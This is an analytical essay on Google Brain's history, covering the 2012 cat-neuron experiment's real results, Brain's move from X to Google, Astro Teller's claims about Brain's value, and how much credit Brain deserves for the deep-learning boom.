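The cat unit is thus much weaker than its reputation suggests. It got about a quarter of the images wrong, while labelling every image "not a cat" would have got about a third wrong. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Le and colleagues used the labelled test images to choose both the best unit and its cut-off. But they gave the simple filters the same advantage by picking the best of 100,000, so this doesn't explain the gap between the last two columns. The face unit had evidently learned from the faces in the videos, because the best score for faces dropped to 72.5% when they removed images with detectable faces from the training data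 and trained the network again.

The network's design mattered as well as its computing power, though the experiment is often taken as proof that size was what mattered. Le and colleagues ran other methods on the same 1,000 machines for three days, and a more conventional six-layer autoencoder scored only 70.9% on faces, worse than the simple filter.

X wrongly says on its page that the team fed the network "random thumbnails of images of cats" from the 10 million videos. The frames came from videos of every kind, and cats appeared because people film them a lot. The error matters because a network that had seen only cats would have had no occasion to learn what distinguishes a cat from anything else. X also claims on the page that the project demonstrated a theory of how the brain works, in which single neurons detect significant objects. Le and colleagues were more careful, saying they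 thought their result suggested that a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just from seeing many of them. They also noted that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their network.

People also misremember the scale. Le himself later spoke of 16,000 machines and about a week of training. According to the paper, training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each, or 16,000 cores in total. X's figure of 16,000 processors is right if "processors" means cores.

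The blurry picture of a cat that circulated worldwide was the pattern of pixels that the team had calculated would make the cat unit respond most strongly, not a frame from a video. Ng has described Le calling him over to his desk to see the picture on the screen.

For engineers at Google, the more useful result was on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team first trained a network on YouTube and ImageNet images without labels, then trained it further with ImageNet's labels. The network chose the correct category out of about 22,000 for 15.8% of the images, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result.

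Most of that gain came from training a very large network on labelled data. The same network reached 13.6% without the unlabelled images, accounting for 4.3 of the 6.5 percentage points gained. On an older, easier version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the network beat the previous record of 16.7% only with the help of the unlabelled images, scoring 19.2% with them and 16.1% without them. Ng later said that almost everyone in the field had overestimated how much learning from unlabelled data would achieve in the short term.

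### The move to Google

Brain left X in late 2012. X says the team left because it had developed and proved its technology and was ready to use it across Google's products, so it "graduated from X back to Google". Teller was running X by then, but X's page does not name who made the decision.

The explanation fits what the team was already doing. The team had been working with groups across Google to show that it was useful, and the speech network in the DistBelief paper was meant for a commercial speech recognition service. By the end of 2012, Brain had a working system and potential users elsewhere in Google, so it was ready to leave by X's usual standard.

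Brain did not become an Alphabet company, as Waymo did four years later, partly because Alphabet did not exist yet. The realistic alternative was an independent start-up, which would have suited Brain badly. It trained its networks on Google's machines, took its images from YouTube and relied on Google's engineers. An independent Brain would have had to pay for all of these or do without them. It also had nothing obvious to sell. Waymo could offer rides, but Brain had a method and some software that made other products better, and Google had the most products to improve.

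Some deep learning researchers started companies at the time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, formed DNNresearch with Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky. Jacobs (2025) recounts in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* that the three put the company up for auction, and that Hinton joined Google as a "64-year-old intern" under Dean. Google won the auction, so DNNresearch also became part of Google.

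## Teller's claims for Google Brain, and its part in the deep learning boom

### The 2015 claim about value

In February 2015, a little over two years after Brain had moved to Google, Teller told the New York Times it would be fair to say that Brain "is producing in value for Google" an amount "comparable to the total costs of Google X" (quoted in Business Insider India's *CRITICS BE DAMNED*, 2015). He added that Brain was just one of the things X had spun out.

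Teller worded this claim carefully, since "comparable" does not mean greater and "value" does not mean revenue. The claim is also ambiguous, because it compares what Brain was producing at the time with a total, and Teller gave no period for either.

Later versions of the claim were less cautious. Business Insider India's headline had Google saying that its moonshots "do, in fact, make money", although the article noted that none of the famous ones had. An older copy of Wikipedia's *Google Brain* has Teller saying that Brain paid for the entire cost of X. In *Google* (2025), an episode of the business history podcast Acquired, the hosts said the gains from Brain had "way more than funded" the other bets at X and throughout the company. Their version increases the claimed benefit and extends it to experiments outside X, and Teller's quoted answer supports neither change.

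He gave no figure or method, and Google has never reported Brain's earnings or X's costs separately, so his claim can only be checked roughly. The car project, the only large part of X with a known cost, had spent $1.1 billion by the end of 2015. Alphabet later reported that all its ventures outside Google's main business lost about $1.9 billion in 2014, but that included companies outside X, such as the thermostat maker Nest. A reasonable guess is that X cost one to three billion dollars in its first five years.

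Google took in roughly $60 billion from advertising in 2014, so a 1% improvement would have brought in about $600 million a year. At that rate, Brain would have covered $2 billion in costs in a little over three years. The hosts of Acquired also reason that a small improvement to a huge business is worth a lot.

But in February 2015, Brain's best-known successes were in speech recognition and photo search, which Google offered for free. Google did not reveal until October that it was using RankBrain, a machine learning system that Greg Corrado worked on, to help rank search results. Either Brain was already improving advertising in ways Google had not disclosed, or much of the value Teller had in mind was still to come.

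A proper calculation would also subtract what Google had spent on Brain since 2012, including salaries, machines and the $44 million it paid for Geoffrey Hinton's company, and leave out whatever Google would have gained from neural networks without Brain. Teller's claim is believable as a guess at what Brain would eventually be worth, but unsupported as a statement of what it had earned by 2015.

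Brain let Teller argue that X had already given Google its money's worth, which was useful because Google had just stopped selling Glass to consumers, Loon's balloons kept coming down, and the car was years from a product. Two years later, Alphabet's ventures outside its main business were losing about $3.6 billion a year, according to Fortune (2017). When an interviewer asked Obi Felten why Alphabet kept funding X, Felten made a different case, calling X "a bet that the shareholders are making" and saying its goal was new companies that could one day be as big as Google.

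Brain, which went back into Google, fits that goal badly. X's budget also drew attention despite Teller's claim. Ruth Porat became chief financial officer three months after Teller's interview, and Magzter's *Google Returns To The Earth* (2016), a Bloomberg Businessweek feature on the new financial discipline, used X as its example.

### What Brain did, and where it was at the time

The historical claim is bolder. X's website says Brain's work was "central" in taking deep learning from "the academic arena to the commercial prime time". The Moonshot Podcast describes the innovations of Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean in almost the same words, but X also produces the podcast, so it isn't independent support for the claim.

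Most of the evidence dates from after Brain had left X.

| Year | Development | Result | Brain's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Sorting photographs into about 22,000 categories | 15.8% correct, up from 9.3% | X |
| 2012 | Neural speech recognition on Android | 12.3% of words wrong in tests, down from 16.0% | X |
| 2013 | Photo search | Average precision doubled in Google's tests | Google |
| 2014 | Sequence-to-sequence translation | Score of 34.8, against 33.3 for an older method | Google |
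| 2015 | TensorFlow released; Google's own AI chips in use | Shared tools and cheaper computing | Google |
| 2016 | Neural networks in Google Translate | About 60% fewer errors on simple sentences | Google |
| 2017 | The Transformer | Score of 28.4, more than 2 points above the previous best | Google |

Speech recognition best supports X's claim, because deep learning reached a product with millions of users while Brain was still at X. But Brain shares the credit with Navdeep Jaitly, one of Hinton's students at Toronto, who had brought the method to Google's speech team as an intern in 2011.

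Photo search also came only partly from Brain. Google's engineers modelled its networks on AlexNet, a program that Hinton's group had written at the University of Toronto, and trained them with Brain's software, which let them use the design at Google's scale.

That became Brain's usual role. Fortune (2016) credited the team with more than 1,000 deep learning projects, in products such as YouTube, translation and photos. The number probably counts uses of Brain's software across Google, not just projects that Brain ran, and it doesn't measure how much each one helped. Dean (2017) wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* that the team had worked machine learning into products that hundreds of millions of people used every day, including Translate and Maps.

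TensorFlow, which replaced DistBelief, extended Brain's influence beyond Google. The company released it free in November 2015. Dean discussed it at Stanford in August 2026, hours after announcing that he was leaving Google. According to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), he said its central idea was to let researchers describe a calculation abstractly and have the software map it onto whatever chips were available. Before that, groups had repeatedly built their own tools and struggled to reproduce one another's results. Dean named two mistakes. TensorFlow was late to let users run each step immediately and see the result, and a directory of loosely related contributions grew until it confused developers. PyTorch, a rival from Facebook, ran steps immediately from the start, and most researchers eventually moved to it.

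The success of speech recognition led Google to design its own AI chips. In 2013 the company calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks would double the computing demand on its data centres. Its hardware engineers designed the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip specialised for neural network arithmetic, and had it running in data centres by 2015.

The research that led to today's chatbots also came after X. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le trained one network to read a sentence word by word and turn it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second to write the translation from that list, one word at a time. A single list loses detail, particularly from long sentences. At about the same time, researchers in Montreal found a remedy called attention, which lets the second network use all the source words and give more weight to those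 that matter for the word it is writing. The scores in the table measure overlap with human translations, out of 100.

The Transformer kept attention but dropped word-by-word reading. It compares every word in a passage with every other word at once, so a chip can process the whole passage in parallel during training, which made much larger language models practical. The Transformer paper's eight authors came from Brain, other parts of Google Research and the University of Toronto, though the hosts of Acquired credit the invention to Brain. One author, Noam Shazeer, had been building language models at Google since the early 2000s.

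In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, so people sometimes credit Brain with DeepMind's work. When Teller appeared on TechStuff, the host said Brain had helped produce the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Part of that prize was for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but DeepMind had built AlphaFold before the merger. Teller answered the rest of the question without correcting the claim.

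### Toronto, Microsoft and the auction

AlexNet did more than Brain's cat experiment to convince researchers elsewhere. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. According to Acquired, earlier winners had missed about a quarter of the images, and AlexNet missed about 15%.

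AlexNet was trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games, which cost a few hundred dollars each. It had about 60 million parameters, far fewer than the cat network, and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs instead of unlabelled video frames. Brain was right that bigger networks would work better, but for the next few years the field mostly followed AlexNet in using graphics chips and labelled data. It could do so partly because Fei-Fei Li, then at Stanford, had organised the labelling of about 14 million images for ImageNet.

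The hosts of Acquired give the cat paper much more credit. They suggest that it led to hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue for Google, Facebook and ByteDance, because software that can recognise what is in a video can recommend it. They offer no evidence linking the experiment to those recommendation systems. They have better evidence of how people inside Google saw the paper, since Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, told them he remembered it crossing his desk as a key moment.

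Microsoft's speech research is stronger evidence against calling Brain "central". Hinton and his students began working with Microsoft in 2009, before X existed. In August 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network had cut the share of words transcribed wrongly in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%, using the same training data as the older method. Brain was then a few months old and had a handful of people. A 2012 survey collected similar results from Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google. Several groups were bringing deep learning to commercial speech recognition, and Brain was not the first.

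The sale of Hinton's company, DNNresearch, showed that demand for deep learning researchers was already strong. Acquired recounts that Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered $12 million. Hinton did not know whether that was fair, so he ran an auction from his hotel room at a conference in Lake Tahoe, with each bid restarting a one-hour clock. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind joined in, but DeepMind, a two-year-old start-up, soon dropped out for lack of money. At $44 million the three researchers stopped the bidding and chose Google because they wanted to work there. Facebook did not bid, but in 2013 it hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to build its own laboratory.

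### Whether it would have happened without X

The boom would almost certainly have happened without Google Brain. AlexNet did not build on DistBelief, Microsoft had its own speech recognition results, and by the end of 2012 companies on three continents were competing for people with deep learning expertise.

It is less clear whether Google would have started something like Brain outside X. Many of the ingredients were in place before X existed. According to Acquired, Thrun persuaded Page and Brin to bring professors into Google part-time, and invited Hinton to give a talk there in December 2007. Ng later came to Google through the same part-time arrangement.

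Google had also turned language research into products before Brain. In the early 2000s Shazeer and another engineer, Georges Harik, built a model of which words tend to follow which. It produced the "did you mean" spelling suggestions in search, and Dean used it to match advertisements to web pages. In about 2007, Google's translation researchers won a government competition with a model trained on two trillion words. It took 12 hours to translate a sentence, and they had no plans to release it. Dean spent a few months rewriting it so that many machines could work on a sentence at once, which cut the time to a tenth of a second, and Google put it into Translate. Neither model was a neural network, but Dean had sped up the translation model without needing a separate laboratory, and he did much the same kind of work for Brain four years later.

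On the other hand, Google had already tried large neural networks twice, in projects called Brains on Borg and Cortex, and neither really worked. The hosts say this left its researchers doubtful that such networks would ever run well on Google's machines. Their doubt was a good reason to start the project elsewhere, and at X, Ng needed to convince only Thrun and Page. The hosts do not explain why the earlier attempts failed, though, and slower computers may have contributed as much as the setting.

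X probably gave Google a lead of a year or two. Without Brain, Jaitly's work would still have shown the speech team what neural networks could do in 2011, and AlexNet would have shown the same for images in late 2012. But a short lead can have lasting effects when a few dozen people hold most of the expertise. Hinton had spent time at Google under Dean before the auction, and he and his students picked Google when they could have let the price rise. They might have chosen differently if Google had had no neural network team. Sutskever then worked on sequence-to-sequence translation with Le, whom Ng had brought in. X's largest contribution to the field may therefore have been helping Google attract people, though this is harder to measure than the results in the table.

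### How Brin, Teller, Ng and Dean assign credit

Brin called Brain the most important project to come out of X, according to the published summary of *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin*, recorded for X's podcast in 2026. He cited its early work on neural networks, when the field was unpopular, and its merger with DeepMind. Brin helped to create X and supervised it, so he is not a neutral judge. He was also comparing Brain only with X's other projects. Ranking it above Waymo is reasonable, because Brain's methods have reached far more people, but that does not make Brain central to the history of deep learning.

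Teller's own claim is more modest than those on X's website. He told TechStuff in 2025 that X was "one of the groups that set off" the current wave of AI, which is about right. The James Altucher Show went further in its notes to *Astro Teller on Moonshots, Self-Driving Cars, and the Future of Innovation* (2025), crediting Brain with having "kickstarted the modern AI revolution", though the wording is the show's and may not be Teller's.

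X's podcast introduces Ng as "the founder of Google Brain" in one Deep Dive episode and praises Dean's "pioneering work scaling neural networks" in another. Neither description mentions Corrado, the third founder, and he is not among the people thanked in the main episode about Brain. Ng himself credits Thrun.

Dean tends to credit scale. In his 2026 talk, as Huxiu summarises it, he said deep learning had united branches of AI that had used separate methods, and had shown that larger models brought large gains. He also said that big technology companies are better suited to building infrastructure and funding long research, while small teams can concentrate on one goal and can now rent excellent computers. He had just founded a small team of his own, Discovery Loop, to automate scientific research. By that reasoning, X's part in Brain was to give a small team room to concentrate.

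Teller thinks X should stay out of the race to build large language models, which Brain helped to start. He told TechStuff that everyone was now rushing at them and "the world does not need us rushing at that". In his view, X should look for work that will matter as much in thirteen or fifteen years as Brain's does today, and most of it should look unpromising at first. He is especially interested in biology, where engineers reprogram cells largely by trial and error because they cannot yet simulate what a change will do.

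He does not mean that X should avoid AI. The podcast episode about Brain also features Codey, which writes and rewrites software, now one of the most crowded parts of the field. It is harder to accept how often he expects X to repeat Brain's success. He said X starts about a thousand things a decade and that its job is for one in a hundred to become as important as Brain. That would be about ten such successes a decade, but X has produced one in its first sixteen years.
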